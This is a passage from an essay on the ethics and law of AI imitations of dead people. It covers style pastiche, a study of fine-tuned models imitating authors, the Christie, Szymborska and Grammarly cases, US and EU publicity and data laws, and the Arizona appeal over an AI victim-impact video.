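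It helps more to ask whether the imitator makes claims about the author's opinions. Readers learn nothing about Southey's beliefs from Carroll's poem. Holbrook's audiences heard things Twain had written, whereas Travers Smith told her readers that Wilde despised a novel published after his death.

### From a poem to an opinion about immigration

Suppose someone asks a model for a poem about a kettle in the manner of Emily Dickinson, who died in 1886. It begins:

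*The Kettle keeps its Sabbath —*
*And hums before it prays —*

Suppose a woman asks an AI for a poem in Emily Dickinson's style and posts it online under the title "After Dickinson". People could complain that the poem is feeble or that she did no work for it, but those complaints would apply equally to a poem in nobody's style. Even if the poem included the line "I never trusted Heaven", it wouldn't be evidence that Dickinson had lost her faith. Dickinson told the critic Thomas Wentworth Higginson in 1862 that the "I" in her own verse did not mean her, but "a supposed person".

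If a publisher sells the same poem and claims it is a newly discovered work by Dickinson, the new objection is false attribution. Buyers pay for something she didn't write, scholars may revise their account of her development, and readers may judge her by lines she would have thrown away. If the publisher admits that AI wrote the poem but advertises it as "the new Emily Dickinson", buyers know what they are getting, and the remaining complaint is that the publisher is using her name to sell it. Some places give heirs a legal right to control that use of a name, separately from copyright.

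Next, a radio station interviews "Dickinson" about the poem. The "I" now refers to Dickinson herself. In her answers, "Dickinson" says that the kettle stands for God and that she got the idea in her mother's kitchen. The new objection is that the programme invents testimony. Listeners usually treat an author as the best witness to her own life and to what she meant, so they may think her answer settles a question that a critic could only argue about. With a label at the start, listeners would know that Dickinson isn't speaking, but not whether the kitchen story came from her letters.

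Finally, the presenter asks "Dickinson" about an immigration bill, and the AI, speaking as her, opposes it. This uses her reputation to support one side of a dispute she knew nothing about. No letter could confirm or refute the answer, and different wording would probably have produced the opposite one. The people affected now include anyone with a stake in the bill, even those who have never read Dickinson.

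Writing in an author's style isn't the same as speaking as the author, though identical words can do either. The interview differs most from writing in the author's style. A publisher can correct a false attribution by changing the name on the cover, but removing the invented testimony from the interview would leave almost nothing.

### Experts against fine-tuned models

All this assumes that readers know who wrote what they are reading, which they may not be able to tell from the text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. Each writer received 20 excerpts from a famous author, a description of the author's style and an outline for a passage of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The 50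 authors included Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf and Margaret Atwood.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt. Then they trained that author's copy to produce each excerpt from its summary, leaving the passages that the human writers were imitating out of the training data.

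The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often the writers and readers chose the AI excerpt. The percentages for prompted models were calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Judgement | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
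| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning raw output into a publishable book.

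The comparison somewhat favored the fine-tuned models. They had trained on everything the author published, while the human writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered. The outlines also came from real passages, so the original author had already decided what would happen. The result shows that style has become easy to copy, but it doesn't show that a model could have thought of *Mrs Dalloway*.

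All 30 authors in the fine-tuning test were alive, because Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to study the threat to authors' livelihoods. Hemingway and Woolf appeared only in the prompting test. But the method doesn't require a living author, and the models did about as well for authors who had written relatively little. *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) describes smaller models fine-tuned on dead novelists, including Louisa May Alcott and Herman Melville. It adds little, because its human evaluation was informal and cited a sentence's use of words like "courage" and "resolution" as evidence of Alcott's style.

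Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 of the expert writers after telling them that they had preferred some of the AI excerpts. Many lost confidence in their own taste. Some began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it and less for the quality of its prose. Process and intention are also the right things to examine when deciding whether a text wrongs a dead author, which the words of the kettle poem couldn't settle.

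### Christie, Szymborska and Grammarly

In 2025 BBC Maestro, which sells online courses, released 11 lessons on crime writing presented by Agatha Christie, who died in 1976. The actor Vivien Keene performed the part, and visual effects artists used licensed images to give her Christie's face. Eastern Eye reports that the voice came from restored recordings and AI-enhanced technology. BBC Studios' *The Mystery of Agatha Christie’s Writing Methods Brought to Life* credits four Christie scholars with reconstructing her views on writing in her own words, with her family's full support and approval. Her great-grandson James Prichard, who runs Agatha Christie Limited, said, "This was not written by AI."

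The course is therefore closer to Holbrook's Twain than to the Dickinson interview. Scholars can trace the advice to something Christie wrote or said, although she never arranged it into a course or agreed to teach one. Her heirs, who have an interest in keeping her popular, gave permission for it. *In a class of her own* (2025), an otherwise admiring account from the European Broadcasting Union, says she may have been "downright uneasy" about it.

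Radio Kraków's youth-oriented station, Off Radio Kraków, went much further in October 2024. After replacing its presenters with AI-generated ones, it broadcast a simulated interview with the Polish poet Wisława Szymborska, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1996 and died in 2012. The Star's *Dead Poet Talking* (2024) says the station billed it as a "unique interview". The editor-in-chief told Radio Kraków that staff wrote the questions, AI suggested how Szymborska would have answered, and the station then modelled her voice. According to Gamepressure's *Radio Lays Off Journalists and “Hires” AI, Then Interviews Nobel Laureate*, the simulated Szymborska discussed Han Kang, the South Korean novelist who had just won the 2024 prize.

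This interview was also authorised, at least in part. Michał Rusinek, Szymborska's former secretary, runs the foundation that manages her estate, and the AI Incident Database notes that he reportedly gave permission to use her voice. He defended the result at first. According to Polskie Radio, he thought that the answers suited her style quite well, even if she wouldn't have said all of them, and that the broadcast misled no one. He later called the interview "horrible" and complained that it made her sound bland and naïve.

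Rusinek's change of mind shows the limits of permission to use a voice. He knew Szymborska well and had every right to speak for the foundation, but his permission did not make the answers her opinions. He may also have been too optimistic about the audience. Tech.co's *Polish Radio Station Drops AI Presenters Following Backlash* points out that listeners who tuned in halfway through would naturally take the interview for a real one. The station withdrew its AI programmes after a week.

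In 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature that let paying users upload a draft and receive AI feedback "inspired by" named experts. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) lists Stephen King and Steven Pinker among them, and says that the experts, "both dead and alive", had not consented. The dead included the Cambridge historian David Abulafia, who died on 24 January 2026, less than two months before the medievalist Verena Krebs found the tool offering feedback in his name, according to Intelligibberish's *Grammarly's 'Expert Review' Impersonates Dead Academics Without Consent* (2026). The astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996, was reportedly also listed.

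Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes a disclaimer stating that the references to experts were for information only and implied no endorsement. But the experts' names were what made the feature appealing. A history student would value a tip about footnotes more if it seemed to reflect Abulafia's judgement, but he had never seen her essay. The feature used his identity without needing to imitate his prose, whereas the poem "After Dickinson" imitates Dickinson's style without claiming to speak as her.

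The living experts could challenge the feature themselves, but Abulafia, who was dead, had to rely on a colleague noticing it. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) describes the proposed class action that the journalist Julia Angwin filed in March 2026. Grammarly withdrew the feature that week.

### Copyright and the pastiche exception

Copyright generally protects an author's particular words but not their style. If Christie's heirs had owned the country-house murder that ends with a gathering of suspects, they could have blocked much of British crime fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly argue that a thousand people could read Barbara Cartland's romances and write competing novels without infringing her copyright.

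The boundary is slightly blurred. The legal scholar Sobel, whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote, argues that a combination of the many small choices that make up a style may be protectable even if each one alone is not. According to IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026), Advocate General Emiliou, an adviser to the European Union's highest court, thought this could happen when someone closely imitates the style of a single work.

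European law also lets countries permit some borrowing of protected material for caricature, parody or pastiche. In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham and his colleagues looped a two-second drum rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk, under the song "Nur mir". Kraftwerk sued in 1999, and in that case courts have worked out what the law means by pastiche.

On 14 April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a pastiche must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and use some of its protected elements in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it. The dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), plagiarism and concealed imitation do not qualify. Nobody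 has to prove what the borrower intended, as long as a person familiar with the original would recognise the pastiche.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this test on 3 September 2026 and found the sample lawful (Klassen-Rock, 2026, *Metall auf Metall*). The decision covers use since June 2021, when Germany introduced the exception. A month after the ruling, an appeal court in Frankfurt rejected a pastiche defence against a lyricist's complaint that another song used a passage of her words. The court found that the defendants' song plainly had no artistic dialogue with hers. The defendants also argued that AI had generated her song. Schlinger (2026), in *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke auseinander*, reports that AI had produced the music, but the court still protected her lyrics.

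The exception matters only when someone takes protected material, so a poem that copies only Szymborska's manner doesn't need it, though one that reuses her lines might. The court also requires imitation to be open, which fits the moral difference between Proust and Hofmann. But its test depends on what someone familiar with the original would recognise, and a teenager who has never read Szymborska could mistake an imitation for a poem Szymborska wrote.

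Copyright is even less relevant to invented interviews. The radio station could have made up all of Szymborska's answers without copying a line of hers. The copyright claim would then be at its weakest, even though this is the most objectionable use of a dead poet. That is partly why George Carlin's estate also relied on publicity rights when it sued over an AI imitation of his comedy.

### Imitation at scale

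Someone who enjoys Proust's pastiches may still object to a machine that can write ten thousand of them. Proust had to read Flaubert very closely, and few people could have done what he did. Now that a machine can be made to imitate an author for $81, the main limit on imitation is gone.

The US Copyright Office has warned that AI output could dilute the market for the kinds of books a model trained on, though it called this "uncharted territory". In a 2025 case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that such dilution could count against an AI company, but ruled for Meta. He expected established names like Agatha Christie to lose few sales, and worried more about unknown writers trying to get noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results cast doubt on his prediction about established authors, because readers liked imitations of authors famous for their distinctive voices.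 But those readers were choosing between two imitations. The experiment didn't test whether they would choose an imitation of Atwood over her own writing, or whether they would still prefer the AI version if they knew AI had written it.

Dead authors have no livelihood to lose, although their heirs may. The greater danger to them is that imitations get mixed up with their work. If thousands of people post poems titled "after Dickinson", some will be copied without the title and appear on quotation websites under her name. Detection software that misses 97% of excerpts from fine-tuned models won't separate them from her poems. Readers will then have a false idea of what Dickinson wrote, even if everyone who posted an imitation was honest.

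I don't think this makes a single labelled poem wrong, because the harm comes from many imitations together, but it is a reason to manage how they are made and shared. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to imitate individual authors except in parody, and admit that users can get round such refusals by rephrasing. A refusal would also stop a teacher from using an imitation to show her class what makes Dickinson's dashes work, even though most of Dickinson's poems are already in the public domain. Labels have fewer drawbacks. Poets who borrow another poet's manner often put "after" and the poet's name beneath the title. That is enough for any reader who sees it, so whoever copies the poem should copy that line too.

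## What do statutes say about a dead person's voice, face and name?

No statute about the dead seems to require that line. Statutes that limit imitations of dead people mostly concern their names, voices and faces, and legislators wrote most of them to decide who may profit from a famous person's identity.

American law usually relies on the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their identity. A living person whose face is used to sell a product without permission may feel both cheated and exposed, but her privacy claim generally ends when she dies. Property passes to heirs, so the families of dead stars have had good reason to argue that a famous name is property. Elvis Presley's estate did so successfully. A federal appeals court had held that his right of publicity ended when he died. According to *The Wonder of Two*, the estate then campaigned for the 1984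 Tennessee statute that commentators called the "Elvis law".

If the law treats identity as property, an heir can sell permission to use it, and a court can measure the harm by the fee the user should have paid. This approach works badly when nobody would have paid a fee, as with the grandfather who texted about his tomatoes, or when the family objects that a simulation made a dead man forgive someone.

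The length of protection ranges from 10 to 100 years after death, according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026), which also reports that several states were considering longer terms.

### New York, California and Tennessee

Three states have recently rewritten their statutes to address AI. The table compares *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, as amended in December 2025, with California's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) and Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, usually called the ELVIS Act.

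| | New York | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cloned voice or face needs consent | Professional performers who lived in the state when they died | Anyone whose identity had commercial value at death, or because of it | Everyone |
| Term after death | 40 years | 70 years | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use |
| Who consents | Whoever received the right by will or contract; otherwise heirs with at least 51% of it | Whoever received the right by will or contract; otherwise close family with more than half of it | The executor, administrator, heirs or people named in the will |
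| Main exceptions | News, politics, parody, commentary, documentaries, performers shown as themselves | News, comment, scholarship, satire, biography that doesn't pose as authentic | Much like California's, but only as far as the First Amendment protects the use |

New York and California define a digital replica in almost the same words. It is a computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as someone's voice or visual likeness, in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. The person either never gave the performance or gave one that was then materially altered.

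New York also has an older, broader rule about products and advertising. It covers names, signatures and photographs as well as voices, and it protects anyone from the state whose identity had commercial value, not only performers. This can include people who became famous because of their deaths, such as the victims of a notorious murder.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amendment on 11 December 2025, and it took effect at once. MSK's *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025) explains that a producer was previously liable for a replica only if it was likely to deceive the public into thinking that somebody had authorised it, and a conspicuous disclaimer was enough to avoid liability. The old rule also covered only live music and fictional characters in scripted works. The amendment replaced the deception test with one based on consent, so a producer who knows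 that the rights holder hasn't agreed is now liable even with a disclaimer.

New York's exceptions can leave performers unprotected against the uses that could harm them most. James Earl Jones died at his home in New York State in 2024, so the law presumably covers him until 2064. A film that used a clone of his voice for a new villain would need his estate's consent, but a film in which the clone played Jones himself would not, because the law exempts representations of performers as themselves, "including some degree of fictionalization". Yet only the second film would seem to express Jones's own opinions. California and Tennessee have similar exceptions, but these don't apply if a producer deliberately makes the work look like an authentic recording.

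The New York law also leaves out most of the state's famous dead. Ochoa points out in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, a guest post on a law blog, that the original act applied only to people who died on or after 29 May 2021. It did not cover Lou Reed, who died in 2013.

California's law reaches further back, covering people who died up to 70 years before 1985, though the 70-year term has since run out for many of them. Until AB 1836, it covered only merchandise and advertising, as Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead* explains. AB 1836 added replicas in films and sound recordings, with a minimum award of $10,000. But an older sentence in the statute still limits liability to uses on products or in advertising, and New York's statute has a nearly identical one. A film producer could try to use either sentence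 as a defence, although that reading would defeat the purpose of the amendments.

Suppose a Californian actor with a wife and two children dies without leaving the right to anyone. His widow owns half of the right and each child owns a quarter. She can license his voice if one child agrees. The children can't license it without her, because together they own exactly half and the statute requires more than half. Neither his brother nor a partner he never married would have a say. If he had left no spouse, children, grandchildren or parents, the right would end, and anyone could use his voice.

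Nobody has to find out whether the actor wanted a simulation. If he objected, he had to restrict what his successors could do before he died, as Robin Williams did. His family can recover damages only for uses that occur after it registers its claim with the state. Large estates with lawyers will probably register in time, but other families may not hear of the register until after an unwelcome replica has appeared.

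Tennessee's act is the broadest of the three. It defines a voice as a sound identifiable as a particular person's, whether real or simulated. A person can be liable for making a voice or likeness available to the public without permission, or for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular individual's voice or likeness. Right of Publicity Roadmap notes that the protection applies whether or not people exploited their identities commercially while alive.

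Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* also warns AI companies that the rights may in some cases last forever. The right ends only when someone proves two years of commercial non-use after the first ten years, and the ELVIS Act counts the sale of an old recording as use. Presley's estate can therefore keep the right by continuing to sell his records.

### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create a federal right for everyone, famous or not, to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The right would cover people who had already died and last ten years after death. A rights holder could renew it for five years at a time, up to seventy years. Each renewal would require authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the previous two years.

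This renewal rule favours families who use their dead relatives commercially. A singer's daughter who hates replicas could still renew the right, because the committee's version counts the commercial availability of an old recording or film. A private person's daughter would usually have nothing to sell, so if she wanted her mother left alone, she would lose the right after ten years. Her brother could renew it by putting an AI version of their mother on the market.

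The bill would, however, make vague permissions harder to rely on. A licence would have to be in writing and include a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", even if an heir signed it. Under the bill, a court might have to decide whether a permission like Jones's, for future Star Wars projects, covered unscripted conversations with millions of players. (The bill exempts licences governed by suitable union agreements, and it wouldn't affect contracts that people had already signed.)

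The federal bill would exempt news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It would also exempt documentary, historical and biographical portrayals, unless the replica created a false impression that the recording was authentic. California's exception is lost only if the producer intended that impression, but the federal bill would not require intent. Accredited nonprofit schools would be exempt when they had no commercial purpose. Where no exception applied, telling the audience that AI made the replica would not be a defence.

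Senators introduced the bill on 20 May 2026, and the Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, notes that some senators were already worried about its effect on legitimate speech. On 30 September its main Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) says he was concerned about the bill's effect on AI images of the kind President Trump shares and on satire from sites like The Onion. The bill is still pending, but it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

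The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes the bill for similar reasons. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, argues that it would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, objects that it adds a layer of censorship instead of dealing with the privacy harms of replicas. The bill expressly excludes satire and commentary, but those exclusions matter most in court, and most disputes would end long before they got there.

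If a comedian posts a video replica of a dead president, the president's heirs can send the platform a notice with an electronic signature, and the platform must remove the video promptly to be sure of avoiding liability. To get it back, the comedian must sign a reply in front of a notary, under penalty of perjury, and accept that the heirs can sue in federal court. Even then, the platform must wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, and it may choose not to restore it. An heir who knowingly lies in a notice risks a $25,000 penalty, which should deter some abuse, but it won't deter an heir who finds the joke offensive and sincerely believes it isn't satire.

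The bill's supporters include the actors' union, the record companies, Disney and OpenAI, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. OpenAI's support isn't surprising. The maker of a tool would be liable only if the tool was primarily designed or marketed to replicate specific people without permission, or had little other commercial use, and a general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit that description.

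The bill would block many state laws on replicas, except those that existed on 2 January 2025. The exception would cover the ELVIS Act, as Donaldson points out, and presumably AB 1836. New York's amendment came eleven months too late, so the state might have to go back to its older, narrower rule.

### Four products

The exact wording of these laws matters a great deal for the systems people use. The table shows how the three state laws and the federal bill apply to four examples.

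| Product | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only griefbot of a grandfather | Escapes all four | It has no voice or face |
| The same griefbot with his cloned voice, used at home | Probably escapes all four | He wasn't a performer or a valuable name, and nobody releases the voice to the public |
| A chatbot of Thomas Jefferson with an animated portrait | Escapes, except perhaps in theory in Tennessee | He died in 1826 |
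| A novel in the style of an author who died last year | Escapes all four | Style is neither a voice nor a likeness |

The definition of a digital replica doesn't cover the text-only griefbot, however well it imitates the grandfather. That holds even if it invents an apology, reveals a secret or tells his granddaughter that he never liked her. Fame makes some difference, because a name can have commercial value without a voice or a face. A company that used a dead novelist's name to advertise a text chatbot could be liable in any of the three states if the novelist met the state's conditions and no exception applied.

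Adding the grandfather's voice makes only a limited legal difference. New York's replica rule covers only performers, and California requires commercial value, so he has no claim in either state. Tennessee law protects him, as would the federal bill, but only when someone makes the voice available to the public. If the granddaughter posted a recording of it online within ten years of his death without the heirs' permission, she might be liable under the ELVIS Act. If she inherited the right herself, she can authorize the recording. The company that cloned the voice might not be liable even if she is, because its software can clone anyone's voice and its primary purpose isn't to copy his.

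Jefferson's case depends mainly on how long ago he died. The terms of protection in New York, California and the federal bill would all have run out long ago. Tennessee has no fixed limit, but an heir would have to show something like continuous commercial use since the first ten years after his death, and probably none could. Nobody recorded Jefferson's voice, so a synthetic one couldn't be readily identifiable as his, though his face might be.

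These laws don't cover the novel because they protect identities rather than writing styles, and New York and California also exempt books from their product rules. The author's heirs might have a complaint if the publisher put her name on the cover as though she had written it, but laws against misleading buyers would probably suit that complaint better.

### Data protection and family claims

Data-protection law covers information about a person whether or not it is worth money, so it could in principle apply to the grandfather's forty text messages. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't apply to dead people's data, but it lets member states make their own rules, and several have. Denmark applies the regulation for ten years after a death. France lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data after they die.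 Spain lets relatives and heirs ask a company to delete a dead person's data, unless that person forbade it.

Rules like these could stop a company from building a griefbot out of stored messages. They would do little to stop a grandson from building one at home, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. Living people who appear in a dead person's messages still keep their rights, so a dead woman's former husband could object if a company used what she wrote about him.

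In 2025, Denmark's government proposed changing the Copyright Act so that anyone could object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. The protection would last fifty years after death, and ordinary people would not have to prove that their faces had commercial value. But the proposal concerns only imitations made available to the public, so it would not cover private griefbots either.

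Under China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over misuse of the person's name, likeness, reputation, honour or privacy. Other close relatives can sue if none of these are alive. They don't have to show commercial value. Qiao Renliang's father therefore had a legal basis for demanding the removal of the video of his son. The protection has no fixed term, but it effectively ends when no close relative is left to enforce it.

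A simulation doesn't have to be realistic to harm someone's reputation or privacy. A text-only griefbot that told the neighbours about an invented crime could damage a dead man's reputation, so his daughter might have a claim in China that she would lack under the American laws described above. But an eligible relative has to choose to bring that claim. If the daughter built the griefbot herself, her aunt probably couldn't object while the daughter was alive.

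In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI that would forbid companies to simulate the relatives of elderly users. The ban is meant to protect the user, so it would apply even if the dead person had agreed to the simulation.

### Duties to disclose

Other laws require simulations to be labeled rather than restricting them. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is already obvious. Someone who publishes a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. This duty is lighter for plainly satirical or creative works, and it doesn't apply to purely personal use. The act defines a deepfake as something that resembles "existing persons" and would falsely seem authentic. "Existing" presumably means real rather than fictional, though it could be read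 to exclude the dead.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. California's companion-chatbot law, in effect since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users whom the operator knows to be children. A text-only griefbot that remembers its user and asks how she is feeling could easily count as a companion under such laws. Few other American statutes reach text-only griefbots, though the reminders these laws require don't address invented memories like the scarf.

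New York's advertising rules treat dead performers differently from invented ones. Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025) describes a law, in force since 9 June 2026, that requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, but only those whom viewers can't identify as real people. An advertisement starring an invented woman therefore needs a label. An advertisement recreating a dead actress with AI needs her heirs' consent, but once they have given it, this law doesn't require the advertiser to tell viewers that AI made her performance.

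### Rights for people who were never famous

Private people therefore have little protection under most of these statutes. Victoria Haneman's *The Law of Digital Resurrection* proposes giving a dead person's representatives a limited right to have that person's data deleted. Without messages or recordings, specialist companies would have much less to build from. The right would also help people whose faces have no market value, which a publicity right usually can't do.

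Deletion has drawbacks, however. An executor who deletes a woman's messages to prevent a griefbot also takes them from the sister who only wanted to reread them. An embarrassed family could use the same power to destroy evidence that a biographer or journalist needs. Deletion also doesn't prevent someone from making a simulation from their memories of the dead person.

In *Governing Ghostbots* (2023), the legal scholars Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey suggest letting people put a "do not bot me" clause in their wills. This seems better than a right that belongs only to heirs, because it records what the dead person wanted and gives relatives no power to sell permission. But few people make such detailed wills, and a company may never see the ones that exist.

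An enforceable right not to be simulated after death would also restrict what living people can say. People are generally free to write memoirs about their parents, invent dialogue for dead presidents and imagine what an old friend would have thought. American constitutional law protects much of this even when the family hates it. A man who uses a chatbot to write a scene about his father isn't obviously doing anything different. The case for restriction is stronger against a company that sells strangers conversations with a particular dead woman, since the company could check whether she had refused and would lose only one product by respecting her refusal.

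Private use is harder to regulate. If a widower describes his late wife to a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to speak as her, a law could stop him only if the company recognised that she was a real person, knew that she had refused to be imitated and monitored his conversation closely enough to intervene. That monitoring would intrude on a conversation that is likely to be very private.

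## What have courts decided?

No court seems to have ruled on a private conversation like the widower's. The disputes that have reached judges concern public portrayals of dead people, in a courtroom, a film, a novel or an advertisement, and several ended without a clear answer. A ruling is a court's decision on a legal question, and lower courts in the same place usually have to follow a higher court's ruling. In a settlement, the parties agree to end the case without a court deciding who wins. An allegation is a claim in one side's court papers that no judge or jury has yet accepted.

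| Dead person | Work in dispute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Pelkey | An AI video in which he addresses his killer | Ruling: a new sentencing hearing must take place |
| George Carlin | An hour of comedy in his voice | Settlement |
| Elvis Presley | Songs from an AI music generator | Allegation |
| Gustaf Gründgens | A novel with a character modelled on him | Ruling for his heir |
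| Marlene Dietrich | Merchandise with her name and picture | Ruling for her heir |
| Albert Einstein | A car advertisement | Ruling for the carmaker, then a settlement |
| Peter Cushing | His digital likeness in a Star Wars film | Ruling for the film's makers |

### Christopher Pelkey's video

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old US Army veteran, at a red light in Arizona. The Copper Courier reports that Pelkey had got out of his truck and was walking towards Horcasitas's car. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

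American courts let a victim's relatives describe their loss before the judge chooses a sentence. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write her statement. In OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), she recalls that she "couldn't help hear his voice in my head". She decided to write a script for him, and the family made an avatar from photographs and a YouTube video. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports that she did this because she feared the judge would otherwise know her brother only from autopsy photos and footage of the shooting.

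The sentencing took place on 1 May 2025. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that ten people spoke about Pelkey and nearly 50 had sent written statements. Wales also played the video. The avatar began by saying it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that in another life they "probably could have been friends", and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

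Judge Todd Lang told the family, "I loved that AI." He said the video felt genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas matched the character other speakers had described. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the maximum he could impose because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

Wales has since said that she deliberately didn't have her brother forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether he would have. The line about God fits that account, since someone can believe in forgiveness without having forgiven anyone, but Lang heard forgiveness anyway. Wales also left out any request about the length of the sentence, because she wasn't sure what her brother would have wanted. Lang remarked, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence," and seems to have treated the omission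 as evidence of her brother's wishes.

Lang, an experienced judge, knew that he was watching an AI video made by Pelkey's relatives, but he still talked about it as though Pelkey had been in the room. In remarks quoted by PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025), he told the family that they had let Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it".

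### Why the appeal court threw out the sentence

Horcasitas's lawyer filed notice of an appeal within hours. He argued that the lifelike video had carried "undue emotional weight" and given Wales's script an authority it didn't deserve. The state and Pelkey's family each filed a brief defending the video, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026). Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that they argued the video was plainly the work of Pelkey's sister and no different from other videos that families show at such hearings.

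On 30 September 2026, three judges unanimously upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. They noted that no Arizona case had dealt with an AI depiction of a victim at sentencing. Horcasitas had not objected when Wales played the video, so he could win only by showing fundamental error, a demanding test that requires a serious mistake.

The judges' first concern was reliability. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. It added that the script was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read aloud in court. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judges' reply that the video came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister". In their view, the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family thinks a man would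 have said and what he did say. The same objection applies to Lee Geon Hui's video of his apologetic grandfather.

The avatar had said it was an AI, but it had also called the video "a true representation" of Pelkey. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the judges wrote. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, reads this as a point about attribution, which seems right. The disclaimer explained how the family had made the video but gave Lang no reason to doubt that the sentiments were Pelkey's, and the avatar then said they were.

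The appeal judges compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a case about the murder of a police officer. In 2013 Arizona's Supreme Court had allowed photographs of the officer's children at his grave, although it thought they came close to being unfair. Those photographs showed something that had happened, whereas the appeal judges wrote that the video "does not reflect actual events".

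The judges also had to decide whether the video had harmed Horcasitas, and their reasoning on this is more open to doubt. They admitted they couldn't tell precisely how it had affected the sentence, but found "no question it played a role". They concluded that it had "so prejudiced Horcasitas as to render the sentencing procedure fundamentally unfair". Yet a message of forgiveness might be expected to shorten a sentence. Wales says Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though the judges quoted several references to it. Lang had also heard from ten living people, some of them angry, who wanted the maximum sentence.

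The best answer is probably that the video made Pelkey likeable. A generous, forgiving man seems a greater loss than a stranger in an autopsy photo, so a judge who warms to him may punish his killer more severely, whatever the man appears to want. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales says she meant to sway Lang, and she has said elsewhere that she wanted the longest possible sentence. Nobody can know what Lang would have done without the video, but he praised it warmly and then gave a longer sentence than the prosecution had asked for, so the worry is a serious one.

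### What other families may still do

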